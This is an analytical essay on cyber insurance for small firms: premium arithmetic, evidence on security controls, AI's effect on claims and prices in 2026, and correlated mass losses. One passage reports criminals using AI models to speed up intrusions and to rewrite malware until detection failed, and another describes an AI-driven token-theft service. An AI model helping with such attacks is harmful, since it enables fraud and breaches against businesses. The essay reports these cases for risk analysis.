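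AI could also make it cheaper to inspect small firms properly. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems, costs $20,000 to $120,000, but Currat and colleagues cite a forecast that automated versions will cost almost nothing. An insurer wouldn't spend $20,000 to examine a customer that pays $7,000 a year, but it might run an automated test on every applicant that agreed to one. It would then know much more about its small customers than it can learn from a form and an outside scan.

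### From expected loss to premium

The basic formula for a premium has three inputs:

Premium = (yearly chance of a claim × average claim payment) ÷ target loss ratio

A hypothetical firm with a 2% chance of a claim each year and an average payment of $150,000 has an expected annual loss of $3,000. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the insurer charges $5,000.

| Case | Yearly chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium at a 60% loss ratio |
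|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| AI raises claim frequency by half | 3% | $4,500 | $7,500 |
| A control halves claim frequency | 1% | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Both | 1.5% | $2,250 | $3,750 |

If AI has made attacks more frequent, the control should save the firm $3,750 a year instead of $2,500.

The invented figures are within the range of real ones, which vary a lot. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition had a claim rate of 1.54% and an average claim of $116,000 in 2025. With those figures, the formula gives a premium of about $3,000. At-Bay's average claim of $180,000 for its smallest customers would give $6,000 at a 2% claim rate. Currat and colleagues reproduce average prices from ten American insurers for $1 million of cover with a $1,000 retention, which reach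 $3,398 for firms with 20 to 49 employees. They label these prices as monthly, but they look like yearly premiums.

The average claim also changes from year to year. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that Chubb's average claim for small and medium-sized firms fell from about $215,000 in 2024 to $142,000 in 2025. At a 2% claim rate, that drop lowers the premium from about $7,200 to about $4,700, so an insurer that set its prices from the 2024 claims alone would have charged about 50% too much in 2025.

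A small insurer would also find it hard to notice a change in claim frequency. With a thousand customers and a 2% claim rate, it expects 20 claims, but the number will often be four or five higher or lower by chance, so a rise to 25 would look like bad luck, though a rise to 30 would be fairly clear. Currat and colleagues note that commentators disagree about how the shortage of data affects prices. Some think insurers charge too much because they add a margin for what they don't know, and others think they charge too little because the market has not yet had a truly systemic attack.

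The firm in the example may not save $2,500 even if the control works, partly because some of the insurer's costs are the same for every customer. Suppose the insurer spends $1,200 per policy on processing and scanning, and commission and profit make up 16% of the premium. Halving the claims then lowers the premium to about $3,200, so the fair saving is about $1,800.

The insurer also has to believe that the firm has the control. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this as a game in which a customer can exaggerate its security to get a discount and the insurer can investigate after a claim. In the example, a firm that lies saves $2,500 a year. If the insurer finds out, it refuses a payment of $150,000, but the chance of a claim is only 2% a year, so the lie costs the firm at most $3,000 a year on average. The insurer would have to investigate more than five claims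 in six for lying to cost the firm more than it saves on average, although a firm that fears bankruptcy would be more cautious. Investigations are affordable because claims are rare. If each cost $10,000, investigating every claim would add $200 a year to the cost of a policy. The harder problem is that the insurer would also refuse to pay owners who had honestly misunderstood the form.

Competition may not force insurers to pass on the saving either. Suppose other insurers can't recognize careful firms and charge everyone $4,000. An insurer that can recognize them could cover a careful firm for $2,500, but it only needs to offer $3,900 to win the customer. The price will fall to $2,500 only when several insurers can tell that the firm is careful and compete for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that competition makes insurers reward precautions therefore depends on how many insurers can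 recognize careful firms.

### Does the price ignore security?

Schwarcz and Wolff charge that cyber premiums depend mostly on revenue and industry, a claim central to the debate about regulation by insurance. The best-known evidence comes from the documents that American insurers file with state regulators to explain their prices. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues asked how insurers set prices and whether they could tell risky customers from careful ones. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many policies had a flat price based on expected loss. Others were priced on revenue or assets, industry, limit and retention, and only the more sophisticated ones used answers from the security questionnaire.

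The criticism was therefore fair to much of the market at the time. But the American market was then worth about $2 billion a year, less than a third of its size in 2025, and the study predates the jump in ransomware claims that made insurers stricter. Insurers now commonly use the scans and required controls described above, which could not have appeared in a study of old price formulas.

A firm's security now seems to matter more for whether it can get cover than for how much it pays. The insurers and other specialists whom Currat and colleagues interviewed said that customers need a minimum level of security but gain little by exceeding it. This makes sense if the insurer already assumes, when setting its price, that every customer has multi-factor login, so that a firm gets no discount for having it but may be refused a policy without it. The wholesaler then has a strong reason to reach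 the minimum, but its premium gives it almost no reason to do better.

Insurers offer small discounts for extra security. The usual example is managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside team watches a firm's computers day and night and intervenes when it sees an intruder. Coalition's *Managed Detection and Response* lists a premium credit of up to 12.5% for customers who use the insurer's own service or one of two rival services. Chubb offers British customers up to 10% off if they use a service from the security company Arctic Wolf. On the hypothetical $5,000 premium, the discount would be at most $625 from Coalition and $500 from Chubb.

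The Arctic Wolf service starts at $36,000 for a firm with less than $15 million in revenue. Even if buying it cut a small firm's insurance premium to zero, the savings would not cover that price. The firm would have to buy the service to avoid losses that insurance doesn't cover, such as lost customers, or because a client requires it. Premium savings can make a cheap control such as multi-factor login worthwhile, but they have little influence on whether a firm buys an expensive one.

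The same leaflet advertises a 90% reduction in the impact of incidents, a figure from a study of Arctic Wolf's own products. If Chubb expected its claims to fall by that much, the fair premium in the example would drop from $5,000 to $500 rather than to $4,500. The service may not help with some incidents, such as a payment to a fraudster, and Chubb may be keeping part of the saving. Even so, the discount is probably better evidence of what Chubb believes than the advertisement is, because Chubb loses money if the discount is too generous.

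The criticism also overlooks how well revenue predicts claims. Expected cost differs by a factor of 4.6 between At-Bay's two smaller size bands, and no single security control in the published data is associated with nearly as large a difference. An insurer that measured security perfectly would still charge mainly by size. However, insurers measure revenue accurately but security badly, which makes any real effect of security look smaller than it is.

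### Which controls go with fewer claims

Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, compared clients' answers about twelve controls with their later claims in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. Phishing-resistant multi-factor login, which a fake login page can't easily defeat, was associated with a 9% lower chance of a breach than ordinary multi-factor login. Each 25-point increase in the share of computers with EDR was associated with a further 10% decrease. If that pattern held from no computers to all of them, the total decrease would be about a third. Marsh McLennan announced these figures without a sample size, and clients reported their own controls.

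Rehearsing the response to a breach should do little to prevent one. Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh's cyber practice, explains the result by saying that planning encourages good habits and better controls elsewhere. It could equally be that firms with good habits are more likely to hold rehearsals.

At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) describes managed detection and response (MDR) as the most effective control against ransomware. That ranking is based on more than 100,000 policy years from 2021 to early 2025, according to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. In its 2026 report, At-Bay says that none of its own MDR customers filed a claim for an Akira attack in 2025, and that every Akira victim that avoided encryption had round-the-clock monitoring.

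The strength of the claim about its own customers depends on how many there were, and At-Bay gives no number. If one policyholder in a thousand had an Akira claim that year and the MDR service did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no claims among 1,000 MDR customers, but a chance below 1% among 5,000. The finding about encryption doesn't include how many monitored firms were encrypted anyway. At-Bay also reports that 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR products. Whether this suggests that the software is not enough unless somebody is watching it depends on how many of At-Bay's customers had those products overall. If 60% did, the figure would mean only that the products made no difference, and if 90% did, it would mean that they helped.

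Firms that buy good security are also likely to differ in other ways. Suppose an insurer has 500 careful customers with a 1% chance of a claim and 500 careless ones with a 3% chance, and a monitoring service has no effect on either group's risk. If 400 of the careful firms and 100 of the careless ones buy it, the 500 buyers will have about 7 claims and the other 500 firms about 13, so the service will appear to cut buyers' claims by almost half.

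For pricing, this may not matter much. Buyers are less likely to claim, so the insurer can fairly charge them less whether or not the service caused the difference. It matters a great deal if the insurer makes the service compulsory, because careless firms would pay for it and still claim just as often. A large discount could have the same problem, since it would attract careless firms and shrink the gap between buyers and others. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they adopted a control, or offer the control to a random half of applicants.

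Academic models often rely on assumptions instead of claims data. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* uses a figure from earlier research in which a $2,960 firewall reduces losses by 80%. The Marsh McLennan data don't support an effect that large for any single control, although a modern insurer's records would include hardly any firms without a firewall.

Coalition credited stronger security and faster responses for a 19% fall in its average claim in 2025. Yet its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) warns that more security tools and spending are not making businesses safer, and that an incident is now twice as likely as it was five years ago. Both could be true, because spending may limit the damage from attacks while attackers become more active. But neither finding is based on a comparison of similar firms with and without a particular control,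 which an insurer would need to set a discount.

At-Bay and Coalition both sell monitoring services, and Marsh McLennan advises companies on security, so all three gain when customers believe that controls work. Currat and colleagues warn that insurers may recommend a provider that isn't the best or cheapest for the customer. Insurers do have a reason to judge these services accurately, since they pay the claims if a service fails. Coalition also gives the two rival services the same maximum credit as its own, which suggests that the discount isn't just a sales tool.

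### Who buys cover, and why others don't

Estimates of how many small firms have cyber insurance depend on what counts as cover. In the UK government's survey, 55% of firms with 10 to 49 employees said they had some cyber cover, but only 15% had a specific cyber policy. Another 40% had cover as part of a wider policy. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 8% had a specific policy.

The British figures also vary from year to year. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that 62% of small firms had some cover, up from 49% the year before. The latest figure, 55%, comes from 241 small firms, so chance alone could move it by about six points either way, and the fall from 62% may not be a real change. The 15% with a specific policy agrees better with Swiss Re's estimate of 10–20%.

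Many uninsured firms have never heard of cyber insurance. In the latest British survey, 39% of the 267 uninsured businesses gave this as a reason, 34% said insurance was not a priority for their budget and 19% said it was too expensive. In a 2024 Munich Re survey of more than 7,500 people in 15 countries, reported by Currat and colleagues, the most common reason was price (33%), followed by not knowing that such insurance existed (26%), not understanding it (23%) and not trusting it (19%). Among executives of businesses with less than $1 million in revenue, 34% had never heard of it, compared with 5% at companies with more than $5 billion.

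More accurate prices wouldn't help owners who don't know cyber insurance exists. They might help those who think it costs too much, but a firm that has to install new controls before an insurer will accept it may spend more on them than on the policy. Owners also worry that the insurer will find a reason not to pay, and stricter investigation of claims could add to that worry.

In the British survey, some businesses that bought cover valued the advice and emergency help more than the money. One interviewee handled security alone at a medium-sized firm, which had taken out a policy the year before mainly to get professional guidance. A small firm with no security staff may benefit more from having someone to call during an attack than from a premium discount for a security control it can't judge.

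The firms that insurers accept are unlikely to be typical of small business. Required controls exclude many of the worst-protected firms, and owners who have never thought about the risk don't apply. Claim rates of 1.5% or 2% therefore apply to a selected group, and the uninsured majority may well be more expensive to cover. Firms that buy insurance because they know they are in danger raise the claim rate, and the published claims data can't show which effect is larger.

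## What claims and premiums show about AI so far

Insurers base next year's premiums largely on past claims, so if attackers suddenly get better, prices can stay too low until the new claims come in. During 2026, warnings about AI cyber risk grew stronger while cyber insurance kept getting cheaper. In June, Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) reported an urgent warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In October, JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon said on Bloomberg TV that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, especially since Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, as The News International (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’*. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted that insurers' prices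 did not yet reflect his warnings.

### Prices through 2026

The insurance broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index of how much prices change when customers renew. Worldwide, cyber insurance prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 because of ransomware claims, and they have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, according to Dyson (2026).

Cyber insurance prices are still falling worldwide, but more slowly. They dropped 6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Insurance Market Expands Even as Global Rates Decline*, and 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth fall in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). A typical customer that renewed in both quarters now pays about 10% less than in 2024. American prices were nearly flat in the first quarter of 2026, fell 2% in the second, according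 to the Taiwanese news report *AI威脅驟增十倍？* (吳, 2026), and were flat again in the third. British prices fell faster, by 7% on average in the first quarter and 12% for mid-sized firms.

These figures understate how much cheaper cover has become, because policies now also cover more. Sam Cheshire of the broker Gallagher says in Garlick's *Cyber insurers question whether the soft market is sustainable* that most insurers that once paid for 90 or 180 days of interrupted business now pay for 365. Some insurers have also begun to cover small suppliers for attacks on their main customer, after a 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production for more than a month. Cheshire also said insurers had little room left to cut premiums, particularly for small firms.

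Dimon's tenfold figure may refer to what attackers could do, because it can't describe claims. If claims had risen tenfold, an insurer with the American market's 2025 loss ratio of 53% would be paying out $5.30 for every dollar of premium, and it would be unlikely to have renewed policies at last year's price. At-Bay (2026) applied the same number to attackers in its August guide to AI risk, suggesting that AI "could mean a 10X expansion" of their capabilities. Its evidence is that Mythos found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws within weeks, including one 27 years old. At-Bay sells security monitoring, so it gains when customers take such forecasts seriously.

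Underwriters disagree about whether prices are still high enough. Several told Dyson in June that they were. Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh said that British claims were "relatively benign" and that prices were still above their level before 2019. But Snape's *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing* quotes Adrien Robinson of the American insurer The Hartford, who called prices "a little disconnected" from the risk. Evan Greenberg, who runs Chubb, has also questioned whether policy terms and prices fully account for AI.

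The rating agencies are worried but don't predict a collapse. Recamara reports that Moody's ranks cyber among the most significant risks to companies, but thinks AI has so far strengthened existing methods of attack rather than created new ones. Moody's expects fully autonomous malware that adapts by itself in three to five years. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes two scenarios. In the more likely one, insurers raise prices gradually and keep their combined ratio (claims plus expenses as a share of premiums) below 100%. In the other, they keep undercharging, lose money for several years, and then raise prices sharply.

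DUAL, an agency that sells cover on behalf of insurers, expects the combined ratio for American cyber insurance to pass 100% by 2027, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*. Firms that sell cover benefit if customers expect higher prices, and forecasts about this market can be wrong. In November 2025 the research company Forrester predicted that premiums would grow 15% in 2026, partly because of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025). That growth looks unlikely because prices are falling about 4%, so customers would have to buy about 20% more cover.

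### What insurers have paid

The insurer Coalition has published the most direct evidence that AI is affecting claims. Woods (2026), who works for Coalition, reports in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that its customers claimed about as often in 2025 as in 2022. The exception was business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into somebody's inbox. These claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods says there is growing evidence that AI automation contributed. Criminals used to write the phishing messages, steal the passwords and read through the inbox by hand, and software can now do much of that work.

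Inbox break-ins often lead to payment fraud, because a criminal who can read a firm's email knows which invoices are due and can send new bank details at the right moment. The insurer Coalition found that the two crimes made up 58% of its claims in 2025, and that 52% of payment frauds began with a compromised inbox. The average loss in those cases was about $112,000. In November 2026 the company warned that AI could push up claims and premiums as both crimes become more common (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). It measured the rise in inbox claims, but the effect on premiums is a forecast.

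The published figures allow a rough estimate of that effect. Insurance Times reports that email compromise alone accounted for 31% of Coalition's claims, which leaves about 27% for payment fraud. Email compromise claims averaged $21,000 among Coalition's Canadian customers, about a quarter of the average for all claims. If the same proportion holds elsewhere, 30% more email compromise claims would add about 2% to Coalition's total claims cost. A 30% rise in payment frauds that begin in an inbox would add another 4%. Together these would raise a loss ratio of 53% to about 56%, and the fair price of a $5,000 policy to about $5,300. An insurer could easily miss a change of that size, or absorb it to keep a customer.

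Claims can also become more common while costing less in total. Canadian Underwriter reports that Coalition's Canadian claims rose by 102% in 2025 while the average claim fell by 66%, so the total cost fell by about 31%. Twice as many claims therefore doesn't show that premiums are too low.

Insurers disagree on whether small firms are claiming more often. Chubb found that its small American customers have claimed more often since 2022, while Coalition's overall claim rate was stable over the same period. The two companies may have different customers. Chubb's average cost per claim stayed fairly steady for small firms but rose sharply for its largest American customers, which Chubb attributes to longer business interruptions and more expensive lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. European claims cost less, mostly because few people there sue, and none of these explanations depends on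 AI.

Ransomware is still the larger expense. Recamara cites research in which the insurer Allianz Commercial attributes about 60% of the value of large cyber claims to ransomware. Bob Parisi of Munich Re told Snape that ransomware attacks had become less frequent but that successful ones did more damage. The clearest increase linked to AI is therefore in one of the least expensive kinds of claim.

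### How insurers identify AI in a claim

Insurers have no standard way of recording that AI played a part in an attack. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data. Allianz Commercial found that most insurers are not set up to track claims involving AI, and Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims center, thinks the confirmed ones are "just the tip of the iceberg".

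A few claims are easy to attribute to AI. Woods describes an employee who joined a video call with what looked like the parent company's chief executive, signed a fake confidentiality agreement and sent $190,000 to a bank in Hong Kong. Coalition later established that the executive was an AI-generated deepfake. Ordinary phishing is harder to attribute because the investigator has only a well-written email, which a person or a model could have produced.

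The insurer also has little reason to find out whether AI was involved. Parisi said Munich Re does not treat AI's involvement as the deciding factor in whether it covers a breach, and that he thinks this is typical. The adjuster needs to know how the intruder got in and what the repairs cost. Determining who wrote the malware would add to the investigator's bill without changing the payment.

Allianz is building a system that classifies AI losses by cause. It would have a separate category for "AI-accelerated" losses, in which AI increases the scale of a crime such as fraud or hacking. The category would help only if investigators could recognize these losses and if it separated attacks that AI made possible from those that criminals would have carried out anyway.

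Other statistics also don't measure offensive uplift, the harm that the model added. The FBI puts Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million for 2025, and the security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI, according to Hinton. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives another such figure. If a gang carried out 100 attacks last year without AI and 100 this year with it, the count of AI-linked attacks would rise from 0 to 100, but the victims would be no worse off unless each attack did more damage.

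Changes in the kinds of claim are better evidence of uplift. If AI helps most with writing and reading email, email crimes should rise before others, and Coalition found that they did. EvilTokens, a criminal service that appeared in February 2026, provides a more specific test. It used AI throughout its attacks and let criminals steal login tokens, which keep users signed in. A criminal with a token needs neither the password nor the second proof of identity, so ordinary multi-factor login gives little protection. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). If inbox claims fall afterwards, the service was probably responsible for part of the rise. It can't have started the rise, because claims were already increasing in late 2025.

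### What attackers can now do

Evidence about attacks is more recent than evidence about claims, and more worrying. One concern is the number of software flaws that models such as Mythos can find. If the number recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, but the total is much larger, so the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. Claims won't necessarily double, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of firms and another against only a few. The wholesaler also runs only a small part of the world's software, so not every recorded flaw is a new danger to it. But attackers may exploit more of the flaws later if software makers are slow to fix them.

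Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes what criminals and spies did with its models between December 2025 and August 2026. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that people connected with the ShinyHunters gang broke into one target and were stealing data in bulk within two to three hours. One political hacker used stolen access keys to break into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations. A group resembling a known Russian one had models rewrite its malware until security software stopped detecting it. Anthropic concluded that intent, and no longer sophistication, now separates these kinds of attacker.

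Rosanes treats the report as first-hand evidence that attacks are getting cheaper. The report does show people doing more with less time and skill, but it covers only cases that Anthropic caught. It doesn't show how many other attempts failed or what the attackers would have managed without a model. Most of the named targets were also larger or more sensitive than the firms that buy a $7,000 policy.

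Cheaper attacks matter to small firms because criminals choose victims by what they can earn. Suppose an attempt on a small firm takes a criminal ten hours, worth $30 each, and one attempt in fifty brings in $10,000. The average return is $200 for $300 of work, so the criminal looks for a bigger target. If a model cuts the work to one hour, the attempt costs $30 and becomes profitable. Insurers would then see more claims from small firms and smaller losses on average, much like Coalition's Canadian figures. That pattern could have other causes, though, such as firms reporting minor incidents they used to handle themselves.

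Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl doubt that AI will change crime that quickly. In *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, they argue that AI has not yet fundamentally reinvented cybercrime. They say criminals usually innovate after losing a source of income, and new technology alone seldom prompts them to. A ransomware gang that makes good money with its old methods has little reason to replace them. But most victims now refuse to pay ransoms, so gangs do have a reason to look for something new, which is less reassuring for insurers.

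### Three explanations for falling prices

Three explanations could account for prices that fall while attackers improve, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What the records would show if it were right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Losses have not risen much | A steady claims cost per customer, for similar customers and the same cover | Coalition's overall claim rate was stable from 2022 to 2025, and its average claim fell in 2025 |
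| AI also helps defenders | More attempted attacks, but fewer that succeed or spread | S&P Global Ratings credits faster detection, without counts of failed attacks |
| Competition holds prices below the risk | Claims taking a growing share of premiums, and old claims costing more than insurers expected | The American loss ratio has risen for two years |

The first explanation fits the small-firm claims best, but most of those records end in December 2025, and Mythos and EvilTokens date from 2026. Claims from 2025 can't show whether the newest models have raised losses, and a calm year before their release doesn't contradict warnings about them.

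Security teams also use AI, and S&P Global Ratings gives this as one reason insurers still make money. It also credits stricter requirements, customers' own spending on security, and insurers' decisions to drop or reprice customers with bad records. Those decisions make the average claim hard to interpret, because an insurer that drops its worst customers improves its claims even when every remaining firm faces the same danger as before.

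To separate the first two explanations, insurers would need to know how many attacks their customers stopped. A claims file would show the same twenty claims whether there had been 1,000 attempts or 3,000, but the higher number would mean that defenses had improved a great deal. Security companies that monitor customers' computers have some of this information. An insurer that sells monitoring could track the same firms over time, counting attempts, successful break-ins, and how long each intruder stayed. The distinction matters for future prices because better defenses may fail against a new kind of attack, while criminals' lack of interest could end for other reasons.

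The third explanation has strong support from people who sell cyber insurance. The broker Lockton found that average premiums fell about 11% in 2025 while incidents became more frequent and severe. In February 2026 it described "a rare divergence between underlying risk and insurance pricing", according to Insurance Times. Snape (2026) reports in *Cyber rates keep falling* that American loss ratios were rising and that customers found further price cuts harder to win.

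But a rising loss ratio doesn't prove that attacks have become more costly. If an insurer starts with a loss ratio of 50% and cuts prices by 11%, the ratio rises to 56% even if its customers' losses stay the same. If the ratio rises only to 53% after the same price cut, losses per customer have fallen by almost 6%. The increase in the American ratio could therefore come entirely from cheaper policies. Few insurers publish the data needed to test this: claims cost per customer alongside price changes, with separate figures for small firms and adjustments for broader cover.

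On the evidence through 2025, competition probably explains most of the fall in prices, and modest losses explain why insurers could afford it. Prices lower than in 2024 may still cover expected losses. At a loss ratio near 53%, the average American insurer collected almost two dollars in premiums for every dollar of claims, but that margin has to cover expenses and the rare year when many customers claim at once.

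### How quickly prices can catch up

Cyber policies usually last a year, so insurers can regularly correct their prices. Suppose AI raises annual claims by half, from $3.7 million to $5.55 million, for the insurer with a thousand wholesalers. The insurer responds by raising each customer's premium by half at renewal. Renewals are spread evenly over the year, so the increase takes twelve months to reach everyone.

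| When the insurer begins raising prices | Loss ratio, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 63% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| After one year | 79% | 63% | 53% | 53% |
| After three years | 79% | 79% | 79% | 63% |

An insurer that notices the extra claims within a year has poor results for a year or two. One that takes three years to notice pays about $5.6 million in extra claims before it raises prices. Meanwhile, it would keep accepting new customers at too low a price, which might attract more of them than usual. Responding quickly also requires rivals to see the same losses, because if only one insurer raises its price by half, many of its customers will leave.

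Insurers can correct prices quickly when losses are visible, as they did with ransomware. Claims jumped from 2019, and prices were already rising steeply in 2020. A locked server leads to a claim within days, and most of the costs follow within months.

Prices in other insurance have corrected much more slowly. Cheshire compares cyber cover with directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when people sue a company's managers over their decisions. Its profitability fell for years before prices caught up, and he asks whether insurers knew at the time. He thinks cyber insurers could be making the same mistake with privacy claims, which may take years to develop, and says "our loss ratios may be higher than we actually think they are". Lockton reports that claims from earlier years are already reducing insurers' profits.

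Premium growth can hide this problem. Suppose claims will eventually cost 80% of premiums, but the insurer recognizes half of that cost in the first year and half in the second. If premiums don't grow, the ratio of recognized claims to premiums is 80% each year. If premiums grow by 30% a year, last year's late claims are smaller relative to this year's premiums, and the ratio appears to be about 71%. American premiums have barely grown recently, so growth can't be hiding much there. It could hide more at a young insurer that is quickly adding small firms as customers.

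How much AI threatens this system therefore depends on which crimes it helps people commit. Payment fraud is discovered quickly, often when a supplier asks why nobody has paid, so insurers can raise prices soon after fraud increases. Theft of personal data takes longer to discover. If AI lets criminals copy the files of many small firms without locking any computers, victims may learn of the theft only when the data appears for sale, and lawsuits come later. By then the insurer may have renewed the same policies twice at the old price.

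Attackers can also keep a newly found flaw secret and then use it against thousands of firms in one weekend. Claims would look normal until then, so the insurer would have the evidence to raise prices only after the losses.

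## When one flaw hits many insured firms at once

An insurer with many customers can predict fairly well what share of them will claim, as long as their losses are unrelated. Shared software makes this prediction less reliable, because one flaw can cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week.

### Why a bigger pool stops helping

Suppose an insurer has n customers and each has a chance p of a claim in a given year. The correlation between any two customers' claims, r, is 0 if one firm's claim has no bearing on the other's, and 1 if the two always claim together. The share of customers that claim varies from year to year. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is:

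Standard deviation of the claim rate = √[p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)]

The second term, (1 − r) ÷ n, shrinks as the insurer gains customers. The first term, r, stays the same however large the insurer grows. With a 2% chance of a claim, the standard deviation in percentage points is:

| Customers | Independent claims (r = 0) | Slightly correlated claims (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.97 |
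| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.40 |

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of claiming in a year, expects 200 claims. If claims are independent, the number will usually be within about 14 of that. If the correlation between any two customers' claims is 0.01, the typical error is about 141 claims, and adding customers hardly reduces it as a share of expected claims. A correlation of 0.01 means that once one customer has claimed, the chance that any other particular customer claims in the same year rises from 2% to just under 3%. This small effect adds up across the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 customers.

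In *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) calculate how simultaneous claims affect the price of insurance. They study policies that pay by formula instead of measuring each loss, but the argument also holds for ordinary policies. When claims are independent, the margin an insurer needs, as a share of expected claims, shrinks with the square root of the number of customers. Suppose an average claim costs $150,000 and the insurer accepts a 1-in-200 chance that claims will exceed what it has collected to pay them. It has to collect about 57% more than expected claims with 1,000 customers, 18% more with 10,000, and 6% more with 100,000.

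Lopez and Nkameni then add a shock whose cost grows in proportion to the number of customers. The chance that this shock ruins the insurer doesn't fall as the insurer grows, so the margin has to be large enough to cover the shock at any size. A higher margin also drives customers away, so the insurer may never get enough of them.

### A shared event that strikes one year in fifty

If 10,000 firms each pay the $5,000 premium worked out earlier for a single firm, the insurer collects $50 million a year and expects 200 ordinary claims costing $30 million. If a shared flaw lets criminals into a fifth of those firms one year in fifty, the 2,000 extra claims that year cost $300 million, at $150,000 each.

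Spread over fifty years, the event adds $6 million a year to average claims, or $600 per customer, a noticeable increase that most customers could afford. But in the year it strikes, the insurer owes $330 million, more than six years of premiums. If expenses take $20 million of that year's premiums, the insurer has $30 million left for claims and has to find the other $300 million elsewhere. Without the shared event, even a very bad year (three standard deviations above average) would cost only about $6 million more than usual.

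The insurer therefore has to hold about $300 million in capital, or pay reinsurers to hold it. The investors who supply that money could lose all of it, so they want a higher return than a safe bond pays. If they want eight percentage points more, the capital costs $24 million a year, or $2,400 per customer. That is four times the $600 per customer that the event adds to expected claims. The fair premium rises from $5,000 to about $8,000, and most of the increase pays for capital that the insurer expects to need only one year in 50.

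Reinsurers can cover losses from a shared flaw more cheaply because they can use the same capital to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks, which rarely strike in the same year. Insurers can also use exclusions to limit what they owe, and a government backstop could cover losses above a set level.

The insurer's own records probably wouldn't reveal the danger. The chance of ten years in a row without the event is about 82%, and the claims in those years would look independent. The standard deviation is also a poor guide because the claim rate jumps between two levels. In this example the correlation between claims is about 0.03, but the claim rate is close to 2% in 49 years out of 50 and close to 22% in the other.

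### Earlier mass events

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is still the standard example of a destructive mass cyberattack. Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers at companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which estimates insured losses, put the insurers' share at about $3 billion, most of it under property policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London later required property policies to cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly.

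In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update. CyberCube, a risk-modelling firm, estimated that cyber insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put direct losses at $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, and thought insurance would cover 10–20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The estimates overlap, but CyberCube's covers the worldwide cyber insurance market, while Parametrix's covers only very large American companies, which have high retentions. CyberCube's highest figure is nearly four times its lowest, even though the event was over and its cause was known.

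Ransomware also caused shared losses, because many gangs adopted the same profitable method at about the same time, but those losses built up more slowly. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* puts the resulting rise in American loss ratios at 30 points on average. For the insurer with $50 million in premiums, that would mean $15 million a year in extra claims, a serious loss but one it could recover by raising prices. The shared event in the example adds 600 points at once.

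How much insurers owe when one flaw hits many firms depends heavily on policy wording. On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and held fridges and freezers at about 50°C. *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites a Reuters count of about 350 affected stores and the finance minister's count of about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. The head of one supermarket group put the national cost at tens of millions of euros. Many of the controllers were too old to receive security updates. Cyber policies rarely pay for spoiled stock, so cyber insurers may owe little for the attack, even though it hit up to 7% of French supermarkets in one night.

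### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The real event most like the invented one began ten days later. PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Ferreira reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the bug two years earlier.

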